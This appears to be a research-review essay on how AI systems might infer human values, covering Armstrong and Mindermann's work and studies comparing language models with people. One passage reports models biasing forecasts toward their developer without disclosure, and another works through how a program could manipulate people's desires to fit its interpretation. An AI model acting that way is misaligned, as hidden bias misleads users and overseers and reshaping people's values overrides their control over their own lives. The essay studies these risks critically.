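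Another reader suggested that simplicity might still distinguish someone who competently pursues good outcomes from someone who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that having certain preferences is a stance others take towards a person, not a fact about him, and that our "empathy machine" makes one such stance feel natural. He compares this to explaining thunder by saying that Thor is angry. This seems simple to us because we already understand anger, but for a program that didn't, it would be far more complicated than electromagnetism. For the same reason, assuming that everyone is rational would be simpler for such a program than interpreting people as we do.

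A program may not arrive at our way of interpreting people just by looking for the simplest explanation, but its designers needn't write it out by hand. Armstrong argues in *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* that a simple assumption can pick out a very complex set of values. For example, the instruction "believe what Leon's friends would say about him" is short, but it draws on everything his friends know about people. Programs have learned to recognise cats from labelled pictures, although nobody can say exactly how people recognise cats. Programs may learn to judge motives in a similar way, but someone must still decide that human opinions are the correct labels.

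Armstrong later proposed looking at the comparisons people make in their own minds, such as imagining being rich rather than poor with everything else the same. A program would identify many of these partial preferences, ask short hypothetical questions to bring out more, and combine them according to their strength. Leon's wish that he didn't want to smoke would reduce the weight given to his desire for cigarettes.

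This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the program would use what happens inside Leon's head as well as what he does. But the program would need to know what his internal states represent, which was also the difficulty with Alice's poker algorithm. As Armstrong recognises, counting these comparisons as Leon's preferences is a further normative assumption.

Armstrong wanted to combine all of a person's preferences into a single utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that such functions leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and may ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If Leon's employer offered him money to betray a friend, he might refuse without weighing the sum against the friendship. The paper recommends aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles rather than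 with preferences.

### How human are language models?

Whether a language model can safely use itself as a model of people depends partly on how closely its choices resemble theirs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared how 360 people and 20 language models chose between the same gambles. The choices of the leading models trained to reason correlated at 0.86 to 1 with a rule that always picks the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated with it at only 0.14. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the rule, so the difference may be smaller for other gambles. Their comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is largely responsible for the difference. If so, developers who make a model better at reasoning may also make it a less reliable guide to people's choices.

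Language models also have biases, but these often differ from ours. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the tendency to associate rare behaviour with a small group. In two tasks, models chose the smaller group less often than people did, by 31 and 9 percentage points on average. When Sun and colleagues gave models no context for a purchase, they chose the more expensive product almost as often as they did when buying a treat. A program that modelled Leon on itself might therefore buy him expensive jam every week.

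AI systems don't share all of our errors. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave models a task in which people's own knowledge of where an object is affects their judgement of where someone else will look for it. GPT-5 showed no such effect and gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100 per cent. This helps GPT-5 predict what someone with a false belief will do, but not how people will interpret one another. If it assumed that a teacher reasons as it does, it would expect her to notice at once what her pupils don't know.

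The resemblance is closer for opinions and values in general. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes the view that language models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because so many people contributed to their training data. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers prompted models to hold particular values and found that which values went together closely matched the pattern in people.

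But even a good summary of a group's views may be a poor guide to what one person thinks. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models overestimate how many people in a social group hold its main opinion. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that the further training models get after learning from text makes this loss of variety worse.

Models do better when they have facts about the individual. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people who gave their opinions on three topics before and after reading online comments. None of the models could predict people's initial opinions from descriptions of their backgrounds and personalities, and all six gave too many neutral answers. When the researchers supplied the initial opinions, five of the six showed no consistent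 bias towards either side in predicting the later ones, although some still made large errors about individuals.

### Do they project their opinions onto users?

Choi and colleagues looked for a false consensus effect in the same four models. Because the models' own choices were so one-sided, the researchers told each model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60 per cent of people would write the term paper alone when told it had chosen that option, and 40 per cent when told it had chosen the group. This 20-point difference is close to the 21 points Ross and colleagues found among students. GPT-4's estimates for the same story differed by only 0.3 points. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, though it was generally weaker than in people.

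This experiment mainly tested whether a model generalises from an assigned choice, which isn't quite the same as projecting its own opinion. The researchers say they also found the effect when models chose freely. As Dawes argued about people, some difference of this kind is reasonable when an interpreter has little other evidence. But a language model has been trained on text about a great many people, so its own choice should hardly affect its estimates. The researchers ran these tests in the first half of 2024 and found that repeated reasoning could reduce the effect.

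Later models' values can affect their answers in other ways. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a user mentions an investment and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was in OpenAI, and neither their answers nor their written reasoning mentioned the influence. This isn't projection, since the models were judging a market and not the user. But if a model's values can affect its forecasts without disclosure, they might also affect its conclusions about what Leon wants.

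Researchers can look for projection by comparing a model's answers on someone's behalf with its own answers. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an experiment in which models read people's biographies, vote on policies on their behalf, and separately give their own opinions on the same policies. If the votes for very different people all move towards the model's own opinion, the model is probably projecting.

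### Is it legitimate?

Every interpreter has to start with some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program with no assumptions about planning or values learns nothing about values from behaviour, so an AI system that uses its own psychology can't be faulted merely for making assumptions that go beyond the evidence. But their result doesn't show that the system should take those assumptions from itself, when it could learn how people interpret one another.

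A better argument is that if a program resembles people in some respect, its own response is evidence about theirs. But this evidence adds little if the program already has data about many people, because its own response counts as at most one more person's. Likeness matters more when a program is inferring values, because different sets of values can fit the same behavior equally well. If the program chooses between them by assuming that people are like it, further observation can't correct that assumption, and a program that is wrong about the resemblance may never find out.

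The most ambitious argument assumes that interpretation partly determines what people want. If there is no further fact about whether Leon values smoking, a program can't answer the question without using somebody's standards. Human standards have the best claim, since human practice gave the word "want" its meaning and people will have to live with the results. Charlie Steiner suggests in *Goodhart* that an AI system should choose its model of people by learning how they want to be modeled, instead of deriving one from principles that ignore them.

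This argument supports people using their own psychology to interpret other people, but it doesn't support an AI system using its own psychology where that differs from ours. It also depends on the disputed premise that Leon's values depend on what people think of him. If he has definite values whatever anyone thinks, human judgements are only evidence of those values, and we need some reason to think the judgements are accurate.

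Human standards also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If one culture explained Leon's smoking by his character and another by his stressful job, a program's conclusions would depend on which culture it learned from.

People within one culture disagree too. Many would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in such problems were rational, and that some changed their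 minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's values also reflects the judge's culture, personality and recent experiences.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that these disagreements cover only a small part of the possible explanations. No culture thinks that Leon wants only to do exactly what he does, so human judgement still excludes the strangest explanations. But people do disagree about whether he wants to stop smoking, and a program needs that information before it does his shopping.

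### An interpreter that can change people

A human interpreter who misunderstands Leon can usually do little more than give him bad advice, but a powerful AI system could change him until he fitted its interpretation. As a mild example, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They say that an agent overrides someone's values when it puts him in a situation where his actions serve those values badly.

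A program may have a reason to do this even if it thinks its new interpretation is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a perfectly rational man can achieve 60 points out of 100 by his present values. A program could give him new desires that are so easy to satisfy that he would score 100 by them, while his score by his present values fell only to 59.8. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that satisfying the new desires is what counts. The expected score from changing him is then

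0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2

so the program would change him.

The program doesn't need to take that gamble with someone like Leon. If it concludes that he values his health but gives in to craving, it can raise his score by making him perfectly efficient at staying healthy. If that conclusion was wrong, his new behaviour will still appear to confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would mean taking control away from that person.

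Using human judgement as the prior reduces this danger somewhat, because people would give very little weight to desires that a program had put into someone's head. But the danger can remain even if that weight is small, since the program can choose whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. Armstrong's later work tries to prevent this by using the preferences a person has at a fixed time, and by asking only questions that are unlikely to change them.

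### Keeping several models and asking

A program can use more than one model of Leon. Suppose a model based on its own cognition gives a 90 per cent chance that he values smoking, while a model based on his friends' judgements gives 10 per cent. Buying him cigarettes is worth 10 if he values smoking and −10 if he values abstaining, and not buying them is worth 0. The program can also ask him first, which lowers the value by 1 because it interrupts him, and then do as he says. It assumes his answer will be right nine times out of ten. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

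| Model the program uses | Chance he values smoking | Buy | Don't buy | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cognition | 90% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| His friends' judgements | 10% | −8 | 0 | −1 |
| Both, weighted equally | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With either model alone, the program is confident enough to act without asking, but the two models lead it to opposite actions. When it gives them equal weight, asking is the best choice.

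This works only if the models can give different answers. Ten models that all learned from the same judges may share the same mistake, and the program will then be as confident as if it had only one model. The program must also compare the values the models attribute to Leon, because models that predict his behaviour equally well may still differ on what he wants.

The program must also give his answer some weight. If it treats whatever he says about cigarettes as a product of his addiction, no more likely to be right than a coin toss, asking is worth −1 even when the models disagree, so it will never ask. His behaviour also can't settle whether to trust what he says, and his answer may depend on whether he is craving a cigarette when asked. The program could ask him on a calm morning how it should treat what he says in the evening.
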